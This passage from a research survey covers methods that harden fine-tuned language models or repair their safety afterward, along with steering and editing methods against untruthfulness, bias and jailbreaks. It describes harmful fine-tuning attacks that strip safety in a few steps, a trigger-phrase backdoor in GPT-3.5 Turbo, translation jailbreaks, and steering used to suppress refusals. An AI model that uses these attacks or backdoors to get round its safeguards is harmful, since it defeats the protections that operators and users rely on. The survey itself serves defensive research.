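Huang and colleagues explain that repeating a company's full safety training for every customer is usually too expensive and may undo what the model learned from the customer's data. They therefore require a defence to keep harmfulness low without reducing accuracy on the customer's task. These are the two conditions of the repair problem, and the capability to preserve is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on that task.

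### Hardening a model in advance

*Vaccine* prepares the model for embedding drift. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ be the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, and let $h_l$ be the output of the attention heads in layer $l$. As Akram and colleagues set it out, each training step finds the small change to $h_l$ that raises the loss fastest,

$$\delta_l=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{h_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}}{\|\nabla_{h_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}\|}$$

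and then trains the model to refuse with $h_l+\delta_l$ in place of $h_l$. The number $\rho$ sets the size of the change. Latent adversarial training works in much the same way, but there the perturbation represents a jailbreak, while here it represents the effect of later fine-tuning. Each step needs two passes through the model instead of one. *Vaccine* defends this cost on the ground that a company pays it once for all its customers. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) saves memory by perturbing only selected layers.

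*Booster* (2024) simulates the attack on the weights. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ be the loss on harmful answers and $g$ its gradient. A malicious fine-tuner would follow $-g$ to make such answers more likely, so Booster takes one small step of size $\epsilon$ in that direction and penalises the progress it makes:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\lambda\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta-\epsilon\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)\right]$$

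For a small step, the term in brackets is approximately $\epsilon\|g\|$. If the gradient has length 2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the simulated attack lowers the harmful loss by about 0.2. Booster therefore favours weights at which the harmful loss is nearly flat, as Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Antibody*. An attack on such a model progresses slowly at first, but flatness near the starting point doesn't guarantee that it will still be slow after hundreds of steps.

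Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), the method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that held up well in Che and colleagues' tampering tests, simulates longer attacks. If $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, its objective in simplified form is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_A\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta))\big]$$

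The first term preserves ordinary abilities, and the second keeps harmful answers unlikely even after the attack.

### How hardened models hold up

Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to apply nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, trying 40 configurations of each attack on each model. For every model, the worst result that largely preserved its abilities was a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1. In a smaller set of runs, Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, so its larger size did not protect it.

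Five of the 21 models were hardened versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, including ones with circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. TAR did best, lowering the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the original. About eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. After harmless fine-tuning, the average harm score was 0.26 with CRL, a variant of circuit breakers, and 0.35 without it, but CRL made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

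Hossain and colleagues also applied seven hardening methods to three models themselves, using the settings from the original papers. Booster and three other methods changed average harm after malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. TAR lowered average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and the method from *Targeted Vaccine* cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing on ten-option questions, yet average harm after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

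Several of these methods were designed for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned Booster and TAR for it. Without a defence, this attack produced an average harm of 0.56 on both Qwen3 8B and the base version of Llama 3 8B. Booster lowered that to 0.07 for Qwen and 0.41 for Llama. TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, harm was at least 0.82 with either method, tuned or not.

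The weaker attack is arguably closer to what a fine-tuning service faces. In the setting Huang and colleagues describe, the user supplies the data but the company chooses the learning rate and the number of steps. This is a good argument for hosted models, and the result for Qwen3 8B supports it. It doesn't apply when a developer releases the weights, because the attacker then controls both the data and the training settings.

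*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* argues that progress is possible and reports that TAR was the first method to withstand the paper's tests. The small improvement in TamperBench is consistent with some progress, but it came with a loss of capability that few developers would accept. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that found papers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while the best result in tests by outsiders is resistance to several hundred.

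Another response is to add a second defence. Nguyen and colleagues note that hardening is fixed in advance and may not suit a long attack or a high learning rate. Their method, Antibody, hardens the model and also, during fine-tuning, gives less weight to examples that the hardened model rates as likely to be harmful. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that hardened models could still learn harmful behaviour in a few steps, so *Panacea* turns to repair instead. Tiansheng Huang, one of the team, is also the first author of *Vaccine* and *Booster*, so this criticism comes partly from within the field.

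### Projection, pruning and perturbation

Safe LoRA, a 2024 method, repairs a model by removing part of the change that fine-tuning made. It compares the weights of a safety-tuned model with those of the version before safety training, and treats the directions in which they differ as safe. If $P$ projects onto these directions, the repair replaces the LoRA update $\Delta W$ with

$$\Delta W'=P\,\Delta W$$

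in the layers where the two differ most. Suppose the safe direction is $(1,0)$ and fine-tuning moved the weights by $(3,4)$. The projection keeps $(3,0)$ and discards $(0,4)$, which may contain the harmful part of the update but also some of what the user wanted the model to learn.

Antidote identifies the weights that matter most for harmful answers and sets them to zero. Panacea, by Wang and colleagues, adds a perturbation to all the weights. They found that random noise could make a fine-tuned model safe again but lowered accuracy on the user's task, so they optimise the perturbation instead. They report that this reduces harmful output by up to 21.2% on average while preserving accuracy.

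In tests by other teams, these repairs were less successful. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca mixed with 0% to 20% harmful data. On average, the resulting models gave harmful responses to 37.3% of harmful requests. Safe LoRA lowered this to 30.5% and Panacea to 22.4%. In another comparison, on Llama 3.1 8B, Antidote cut harmful responses from 11.5% to 1.5% but lowered accuracy on the user's task from 92.4% to 84.9%. Teams that propose a new method have little reason to tune competing methods carefully, so those methods may do better in practice than in these tests.

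### Q-realign: repair during compression

Developers often compress a model before deploying it by storing its numbers with fewer bits, which is called quantization. This requires choosing how to scale and clip the numbers, and Q-realign uses settings that also restore the separation between harmful and harmless requests.

For each layer of the original, safe model, Tan and colleagues train a probe that gives harmful requests a positive score $w\cdot h+b$. When they compress the fine-tuned model, they minimise a different quantity for each kind of request. With hats for compressed values, the loss for harmless requests is

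$$\|Wh-\hat W\hat h\|^2$$

which keeps the layer's output close to what it was. For harmful requests it is

$$\lambda\log\!\big(1+e^{-(w\cdot\hat h+b)}\big)$$

which pushes their activations back to the harmful side of the probe's boundary. Leaving out $\lambda$, a harmful request with a score of −2 has a loss of 2.13, and one with a score of 2 has a loss of 0.13.

In the comparison on Llama 2 7B Chat, Q-realign lowered harmful responses from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. It can repair a 7-billion-parameter model in about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. In the same study, Panacea added 33.8 hours of processor time to the fine-tuning because it does extra calculations at every training step. Q-realign brought back refusals by moving the activations apart, which is some evidence for Tan and colleagues' explanation. They tested only models with up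 to 9 billion parameters.

### Repair with a single example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired fine-tuned models by training them on one harmful question paired with a refusal. They chose this pair from 256 candidates. Most of the candidate questions came from an existing collection of harmful prompts, and Llama 2 7B Chat wrote the refusals.

Let $\theta_0$ be the original model and $\theta^*$ the fine-tuned one. Let $s$ be a list with a 1 for the selected candidate and a 0 for all the others, and let $\theta(s)$ be the result of training $\theta^*$ on the selected candidate. Leaving out a term that only stabilises the search, the best choice minimises

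$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{harm}}}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta(s)}(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{task}}}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta(s)}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The repaired model should behave like the original on harmful requests and like the fine-tuned model on the user's task. The search selected an example that pairs a general question about getting around security checks with a short refusal. Training on this example ten times completed the repair. The table shows the percentage of 330 harmful requests that succeeded.

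| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The repair made all three models safer than they had been before fine-tuning. Mistral still complied with about one harmful request in six because it had never been very safe.

The method also reversed accidental damage. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to summarise conversations raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1.5% to 30.9%, and the repair cut it to zero without lowering the quality of the summaries. Repairing Llama 2 7B Chat took a minute or two of processor time and barely changed its MMLU score. GPT-4.1 also recovered completely, though its repair used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts.

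In a version of Llama 2 7B Chat that complied with 95.2% of harmful requests, examples of general refusals cut the rate to between 0% and 0.3%, while examples of refusing to write malicious software cut it only to 16.4%. Using more examples improved safety only slightly and lowered accuracy on the user's task.

### Is the safety gradient special?

Zhang, He and colleagues explain these results by the gradient of the loss on the repair example, which determines how training changes each weight matrix. They split it into separate directions:

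$$G=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top$$

The number $\sigma_i$ is the strength of direction $i$, and the strongest directions come first. The share of the gradient in the top $k$ directions is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

Zhang, He and colleagues describe the safety gradient as low-rank. For Llama 3.1 8B, the top 20 directions out of thousands contained 92% of the gradient. They conclude that one example is enough to restore safety because safety depends on only a few directions.

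However, any short example has a low-rank gradient. If $x_t$ is a matrix's input at token $t$ and $d_t$ is the gradient at its output, then over $T$ tokens

$$G=\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t\,x_t^\top$$

This is a sum of $T$ matrices of rank one, so the gradient for a 30-token example has rank at most 30, whatever the example is about. The 92% may therefore have more to do with the length of the example than with safety.

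The main directions for the single example overlapped strongly with those for the whole set of refusals, scoring 0.83 to 0.88 out of 1 on Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the weights along only the top 20 directions was enough to restore safety, but applying this correction at more than about 1.2 times the standard strength made the model refuse harmless requests.

### Could someone undo the repair as cheaply?

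The same account suggests the repair is easy to reverse. Zhang, He and colleagues report that the main directions of the safety gradient are nearly opposite to those of harmful training, so more harmful training should move the model back towards unsafe behaviour. Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples and five updates to raise the share of Llama 2 7B Chat's responses that received the worst rating from 0.3% to 50%. The repair takes about ten updates and probably changes whether the model refuses without removing its ability to give harmful answers. Nothing in the results suggests that a repaired model resists a new attack better than the original did.

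A company that hosts the model can apply the repair last and give customers no further access to the weights. If a customer fine-tunes the model again, the company can repeat the repair. The repair offers no lasting protection for weights that users can download. The repair worked even when the harmful training data included the repair question itself with a harmful answer. Attackers may adapt to the method, and Zhang, He and colleagues leave defences against this to future work.

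### SLDR: repairing two layers

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, repair only two layers and use the repair only when a request looks harmful. To choose the layers, they strengthen or weaken one layer of the original model at a time by a fraction $\alpha$, and count refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. If $c_l^+$ and $c_l^-$ are the numbers of refusals with layer $l$ strengthened and weakened, the layer's score is

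$$\kappa_l=\max_{\alpha}\frac{c_l^+-c_l^-}{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.1 or 0.2. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening layer 13 made refusals more common (a score of 200), while strengthening the layer just before it made them rarer (−185). SLDR takes the layers with the highest and lowest scores and trains a LoRA addition for them on 100 harmful requests with safe responses.

SLDR compares the activations each request produces with those of known harmful and harmless prompts, and switches the addition on if they are on average more similar to the harmful ones. In one test, this raised news classification accuracy to 84.3%, from 72.7% with the addition always on. But anyone with the model's weights can leave the addition off.

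On Llama 3.1 8B, SLDR cut harmful responses from an average of 11.5% to 0.1%, while accuracy on the user's task stayed at about 92%. The choice of layers mattered less than the theory implies. In Mistral 7B, training the other layers left 0.2% of responses harmful, compared with 0.1% for the chosen pair. In Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 0.9% and 0.2% respectively, but training only the highest-scoring layer also gave 0.2%.

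Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also tested the one-example repair and got much worse results than its inventors had reported. It cut harmful responses from 11.5% to 4.1% on their main test, but on three other sets of harmful requests the model did worse with the repair than without it. One of these was the set of 330 requests on which Llama had recovered completely in *Safety at One Shot*. Here, harmful responses rose from 11.0% to 15.5%. The two teams used different training data and automatic judges, and the rerun may not have used the best settings. Still, a provider shouldn't assume that one example will always be enough.

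The damage in the *SLDR* tests was also milder. The fine-tuned Llama model gave harmful responses to about 11% of those 330 requests, while harmful fine-tuning in *Safety at One Shot* had raised the rate above 90%. In its hardest case, a version of Mistral 7B, SLDR cut harmful responses from 49.4% to 0.1%. Jailbreaks still worked after the repair. When the researchers translated harmful requests into Zulu, SLDR lowered harmful responses only from 66.8% to 61.5%. Some of that weakness may have existed before fine-tuning, in which case restoring the original behaviour wouldn't remove it.

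### Do refusals mean safety?

Some studies of repair and hardening count refusals, which can be a poor guide to how harmful a model's other answers are. Akram and colleagues' study of hardened models provides an indirect test because it also varied the strength of a defence that combines Vaccine and Booster. With Vaccine's perturbation at its weakest setting, the model refused 40% of requests after harmful fine-tuning and had an average harm score of 0.340. At eight times that strength, it still refused 40%, but its average harm score was 0.221.

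Akram and colleagues don't consider the pattern established because they used so few prompts. Two runs of the same setting differed by 20 percentage points in refusal rate but by only 0.014 in harm score. Refusal rate was therefore the noisier measure in this small test, and chance is a less likely explanation for the drop in harm score from 0.340 to 0.221 than for a difference of one or two refusals. Because the models were hardened in advance, the study doesn't show how harmful the remaining answers are after a repair.

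A model can also refuse ordinary harmful requests and still contain a hidden fault. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the worst kind of response to 4.2% of their harmful instructions, but to 63.3% when the instructions contained a secret trigger phrase. A company that ran the usual tests on this model would probably have approved it.

The one-example repair worked on faults of this kind without using the trigger. With the trigger present, it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 92.7% to zero in Llama 3 8B and to 10.6% in Qwen2.5 7B. This result gives a hosting company a reason to repair every model its customers fine-tune, including those that pass its safety tests. The company would also have to test the repaired models, because in the *SLDR* comparison the same repair raised harmful responses from 1.6% to 3.4% in a model whose fine-tuning data had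 contained nothing harmful.

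## Do different objectives need different repair methods?

A developer may find that a model repeats a false claim, treats job applicants unequally and is vulnerable to jailbreaks. The developer could use a different repair method for each fault, or the same method three times with different data. A single method would take less work to build and test, and would make it easier to repair the faults together. Repairing them together matters because all three depend on the same weights, so a repair for one can worsen another.

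### The argument for a single method

Repairing false statements, social bias and jailbreaks can be framed as the same problem, which is to reduce a violation $R$ while changing other behaviour by at most $\varepsilon$. Many of the tools are also the same. AlphaEdit uses null-space projection to write facts into a model, and a variant of FORGE uses it against toxic text. The curvature-based repair by Shubham and colleagues improved measures of both truthfulness and machine ethics. Researchers have used direct preference optimisation (DPO) against both factual errors and toxicity. If the problem and the tools stay the same, only the data should need to change, for example from true and false answers to harmless and toxic continuations.

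*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that fine-tunes models to mitigate safety failures with minimal human intervention. The same agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one family of jailbreaks.

The argument is weakest at its last step. Two faults can fit the same formula and still need different training procedures, because $R$ is an average for some faults, a comparison for others and a maximum for jailbreaks.

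### How the form of the violation affects training

Suppose a developer uses gradient descent for every repair. For false statements, let $r(v;\theta)$ be the violation on test case $v$. The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_v[r(v;\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_v[\nabla_\theta\, r(v;\theta)]$$

Each case contributes separately, so the developer can train on a fixed list of faulty answers and their corrections.

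For bias, let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the average toxicity of the model's text about two groups. The gradient of the gap between them is

$$\nabla_\theta\,|T_A - T_B| = \operatorname{sign}(T_A - T_B)\,(\nabla_\theta T_A - \nabla_\theta T_B)$$

When a model is trained to narrow the toxicity gap between two groups, what it learns from a text about group A depends on how it treats group B. If toxicity is $T_A = 0.3$ for A and $T_B = 0.1$ for B, a training step pushes toxicity down for A and up for B, because either change narrows the gap. To avoid making text about B more toxic, a developer has to add a constraint against it or train the model to make all its text less toxic instead.

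For jailbreaks, the gradient depends on the attack $a^*$ that does the most harm with the current weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \max_a \mathbb{E}_q[H(q,a;\theta)] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_q[H(q,a^*;\theta)]$$

After a training step, a different attack may be the most effective, so the developer has to search again, as in adversarial training.

Producing matched pairs and a fresh supply of attacks is much of the work, and early adversarial training took so much compute because it had to search for attacks. One could still say that only the data changes between objectives, but only by counting these pairs and attacks as data.

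Repairs should also spread to different degrees. A factual edit should affect only one fact and its consequences. For example, changing the host of the latest Olympics must not change the host of the 1964 Games. A safety repair should make the model refuse as many harmful requests as possible. At its best, the one-example safety repair restored refusals of hundreds of other harmful requests.

The table sets out the main differences.

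| Fault | Unit of the fault | Is there one correct output? | Methods used | What would prove success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false fact | A question and its paraphrases | Yes | Weight editing, retrieval | Right answers in free text, with unrelated facts unchanged |
| General untruthfulness | The balance of right answers, errors and abstentions | Often, but sometimes the model should decline | Steering, contrastive decoding, preference and abstention training | Fewer errors without a matching loss of right answers |
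| Social bias | A difference between outputs for comparable people or groups | Usually not, since one output depends on the other | Projection, pruning, token-level edits, steering | A smaller gap on new tasks, with no group treated worse |
| Jailbreaks | The most harmful response an attacker can get | No, many safe replies will do | Adversarial training, circuit breakers, classifiers | Resistance to new attacks adapted to the repair, without more needless refusals |
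| Safety lost in fine-tuning | A change from the original model's behaviour | No, but the original model is a reference | Hardening, projection, retraining on refusals | Refusals restored, with the user's task intact |

A correct target matters most for methods that compute a weight change directly, such as ROME. FORGE has to construct a target before it can edit, and no single hiring decision could serve as one.

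### One steering system for three faults

*MASteer* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing the single-method view directly. It applies one steering system to truthfulness, bias and safety, changing only the examples. Agents based on GPT-4o take a description of a fault, divide it into categories, look up references and write 1,000 questions, each with a good and a bad answer. The system then computes steering vectors with four existing algorithms, including the average difference between activations and ITI's classifier-based approach.

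For each example $s$, let $d(s)$ be the difference between the model's activations for the good and the bad answer. MASteer assigns the example to the algorithm whose vector points most nearly in the same direction. If $S_k$ is the set of examples assigned to algorithm $k$, and $v_k$ its vector, the steering strength is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{s\in S_k} d(s)\cdot v_k$$

which is how far, on average, a good answer lies from a bad one along that vector. While the model runs, MASteer compares the new input with the average bad-answer activations for each algorithm and uses the vector of the closest match. The table shows accuracy in percent.

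| Model | Test | Before | Best single algorithm | MASteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 48.9 | 52.5 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BBQ | 59.8 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SafeEdit | 43.9 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 65.1 | 65.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | BBQ | 71.8 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | SafeEdit | 60.1 | 60.4 | 61.6 |

One system improved all three measures in both models and also raised MMLU scores slightly. The best single algorithm varied only slightly. On Llama, RepE was the best of the four algorithms on BBQ and SafeEdit and only 0.1 points behind the best on TruthfulQA. Its side effects varied more. Llama's MMLU score was 57.2% before steering, 57.6% after RepE's truthfulness repair and 51.9% after its safety repair.

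Li and colleagues conclude from the Llama results that fairness is easier to steer than truthfulness. Each of the four algorithms raised BBQ accuracy by at least 4.6 points, while the weakest raised TruthfulQA accuracy by only 0.45. But the order was reversed on Qwen. The single algorithms added 0.1 to 0.5 points on BBQ and 0.4 to 0.7 on TruthfulQA, so ease of steering also depends on the model.

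The main weakness of the experiment is that Li and colleagues turned all three tests into multiple-choice questions. This removes most of the differences between the faults, because the model only has to prefer a right answer to a wrong one, and $R$ becomes an average. The SafeEdit score no longer shows whether an attacker can get the model to write something harmful, and BBQ accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining errors follow a stereotype. The results support only the narrower claim that one method can shift a model's choice between given answers on all three subjects.

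### From steering vectors to weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, also used one formula for several aims, but their method turns steering vectors into permanent weight changes. Let $W_i$ be the output matrix of one attention head, or the write vector of one neuron. Let $v_i$ be the steering vector for that part of the model and $\mu_i$ the component's average input. Each component gets a score,

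$$g_i = \cos(v_i,\, W_i\mu_i)$$

which is positive if its usual output points towards the desired behaviour. The edit is then

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v_i\,\hat k_i^\top, \qquad \lambda_i = \begin{cases} (g_i-\tau)/(\rho-\tau) & \text{if } g_i > \tau \\ (g_i+\tau)/(\rho-\tau) & \text{if } g_i < -\tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The hats mark vectors of length 1. The vector $k_i = W_i^\top v_i$ makes the edit strongest for inputs to which the component already responds along $v_i$. The threshold $\tau$ determines how many components stay unchanged, and $\rho$, which is larger than $\tau$, limits the size of the edits. With $\rho = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0.2$, a head with a score of 0.3 gets a $\lambda$ of 0.5, one with a score of −0.4 gets −1, and one with a score of 0.1 stays unchanged.

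The formula worked for different objectives, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary benchmarks by different amounts. Llama 2 7B Chat refused 49.9% of harmful requests under two jailbreak attacks before the edit and 88.2% after it, but its average accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.3% to 53.1%, while its benchmark average fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. Both losses exceed a 2% tolerance. Sun and colleagues also chose the formula's settings separately for each objective, so the formula needed retuning each time.

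Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the steering method that averages differences over many pairs, was less consistent. It was competitive with Steer2Edit at making Mistral 7B refuse jailbreaks, but much weaker at making models truthful. The choice of models may explain part of this difference, because the truthfulness tests used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. CAA also did worse than Steer2Edit on safety in Llama 2.

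AlphaEdit, which was designed for editing facts, barely changed refusal or truthfulness when Sun and colleagues adapted it. For refusal, they treated refusals as the new values to store and ordinary prompts as the keys to preserve, and Llama 2's refusal rate went from 49.9% to 50.3%. A similar adaptation for truthfulness changed Llama 3's TruthfulQA accuracy from 40.3% to 39.9%. They conclude that null-space constraints are too restrictive for changing general behaviour, but FORGE's projection variant greatly reduced toxic text under similar constraints. A likelier reason is that the adapted AlphaEdit changed the MLP block in only one layer, while Steer2Edit could edit attention heads and neurons throughout the model.

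The location of the edits varied with the objective. Steer2Edit mostly changed a few attention heads for safety and truthfulness, but changed many MLP neurons across many layers to make reasoning shorter. The same pattern appeared when Sun and colleagues allowed only one kind of component to change. Truthfulness and safety therefore look similar in this respect. Correcting a single fact looks different from both, since the successful fact editors work on MLP blocks.

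### Testing each method on the other faults

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how methods designed for one fault affect the others. It compared prompts, steering and decoding rules on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results for Mistral 7B. All figures are percentages except those for MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers out of 10.

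| Method | Harmful requests refused | TruthfulQA (MC1) | BBQ accuracy | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 48.7 | 86.7 | 55.6 | 8.2 | 9 |
| Safety prompt with examples (Goal) | 99.0 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 8.9 | 38 |
| Steering against sycophancy (CAA) | 79.0 | 47.6 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 1.7 | 18 |
| Steering against bias (SEA) | 51.0 | 41.9 | 89.3 | 56.5 | 5.1 | 4 |
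| Contrastive decoding (ROSE) | 82.5 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 52.4 | 7.2 | 12 |

Prompts increased refusals of harmful requests. Their effect on truthfulness was mixed. The Goal prompt lowered it in Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B but raised it in both Llama 3.1 models. Every prompt lowered BBQ accuracy in every model. Si and colleagues count this as more bias, but the same prompts also lowered MMLU accuracy in every model, in several cases to below the 25% expected from guessing. The prompts may therefore have made the models worse at multiple-choice questions rather than more biased. A bias score that separated stereotyped errors from other errors would have distinguished between these explanations.

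Si and colleagues conclude that steering is better suited to truthfulness and bias, but the gains were small and often came with serious damage. The bias vectors raised BBQ accuracy by 2.6 points in Mistral 7B and 2.3 points in Llama 2 7B, but cut Llama 2's MT-Bench score from 7.0 to 1.5. With the same settings, Llama 3.1 8B's BBQ accuracy fell from 83.7% to 72.6%, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90.5% to 7%.

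Multiple-choice questions can miss this kind of collapse. In Llama 3.1 70B, the SEA vectors for truthfulness left accuracy on TruthfulQA and BBQ almost unchanged but cut the MT-Bench score from 8.95 to 1.00. The bias vectors raised the same model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 72.2%, although its written answers were almost worthless. MASteer's good results would be more convincing with a similar check on free text for each of the three faults.

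ROSE compares the model's predictions with those it makes after a prompt that invites bad behaviour, and lowers the probability of whatever that prompt encourages. In all four models, it improved truthfulness but lowered BBQ accuracy. Si and colleagues suspect that such a prompt doesn't easily bring out biased answers, which would leave ROSE little to suppress. If they are right, the nature of bias limits how well ROSE can repair it, and better data wouldn't help much.

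Some of the refusal figures are doubtful because Si and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases. With SAGE, a prompt that makes the model judge a request's safety before answering, Mistral 7B appeared to refuse every harmless XSTest prompt, yet its MT-Bench score rose from 8.2 to 9.1. The matched phrases may have come from the safety judgement rather than a refusal.

Si and colleagues also tried eight combinations of a prompt, a steering method and a decoding rule on Llama 2 7B. Some improved safety and truthfulness, and others improved truthfulness and bias, but none improved all three without side effects. The combination with the highest truthfulness raised it from 31.5% to 41.4%, but it also lowered BBQ accuracy from 46.1% to 35.8% and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 40% to 81%.

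This is weaker evidence against a general method than it seems. Llama 2 already refused 98.5% of the harmful requests, which left almost no room for improvement, and most methods ran with the settings from their original papers. Combining three separately designed methods is also different from designing one method to fix three faults.

### Side effects from one objective to another

Siu and colleagues measured such side effects more systematically with their benchmark SteeringSafety. They steered three models with five methods and tested the results on 18 datasets. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ the score after it, the effectiveness of a repair on its target datasets $P$ is

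$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\frac{y'_d - y_d}{1-y_d}$$

A rise from 0.80 to 0.84 counts as 0.20, because it closes a fifth of the gap to a perfect score. A rise from 0.40 to 0.44 counts as only 0.07. For the side effects on all other datasets $Q$, which Siu and colleagues call entanglement, the formula is

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{d\in Q}(y'_d-y_d)^2}$$

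If one of four other scores changes by 0.10 and the rest stay the same, entanglement is 0.05. Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement counts the same as a loss. That makes sense for a repair that should leave everything else unchanged, but high entanglement isn't necessarily harmful.

No bias repair reached an effectiveness of 20%, perhaps because the models already scored well. The results for hallucination were inconsistent. No method did much for extrinsic hallucination in Gemma 2 2B, while two methods improved accuracy by about half in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering was most effective on refusal, but Siu and colleagues tested it by suppressing refusals, so the result measures how easily steering can jailbreak a model rather than how well it repairs safety. They didn't test steering towards refusal because adding the refusal vector is known to make models refuse everything, and their models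 already complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests.

The next table shows which method had the highest ratio of effectiveness to entanglement for each target.

| Model | Suppressing refusals | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ACE (6.0) | CAA (0.04) | LAT (7.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ACE (7.9) | PCA (1.8) | DIM (5.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ACE (9.7) | ACE (1.2) | LAT (8.4) |

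ACE and DIM remove a direction from the activations, while the other three methods add one. The same method was best for refusals in all three models, but the best method for hallucination was different in each. The best method therefore clearly depends on both the objective and the model. A method can also have a high ratio even when its repair is weak. LAT's ratios for bias, for example, are high mainly because it changed little else.

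Conditional steering, which applies a vector only to prompts that resemble a set of examples, also worked better for some objectives than for others. It reduced side effects for refusal, where many harmful requests are recognisable from their wording, and usually gave the strongest repairs of hallucination. It did worse for bias because questions that reveal bias, such as a normal request to assess a CV, look much like ordinary instructions, so the system couldn't detect when to intervene.

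Some side effects were unpredictable. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. Across models, hallucination steering shifted political answers by as much as 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Social behaviours such as sycophancy worsened most often. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, so a developer who checked only reasoning would have missed nearly all of these side effects.

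Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause of the opposite political shifts. In superposition, a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. If the directions for avoiding hallucination and for left-leaning answers had a cosine of 0.3 in one model and −0.3 in another, moving the activations 10 units along the hallucination-avoidance direction would shift them 3 units toward left-leaning answers in the first model and 3 units away from them in the second. Siu and colleagues' experiments don't test this hypothesis.

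### Data or training method?

An older experiment with general preference training suggests that data can matter more than the algorithm. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless replies, using two algorithms, DPO and PPO (a form of reinforcement learning). On average, the models got 31% better at recognising immoral actions, and toxicity hardly changed. But stereotypical bias rose by 150% and truthfulness fell by 25%.

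Bias here means agreeing with a stereotyped statement, and the models' rate of agreement rose from under 40% to over 80%. The researchers attribute this to data that rewarded agreement with the user in general. DPO and PPO had similar effects, which fits the view that the data determined the result. This evidence is limited, however, because both started from the same fine-tuned model, and that earlier fine-tuning had caused most of the change in bias and truthfulness.

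A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for repair methods that close as much as possible of the gap to a perfect score on several benchmarks at once. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, looked at the scores and tried again. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a method that closes 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another scores 6.3%, rather than the 20.5% an arithmetic mean would give.

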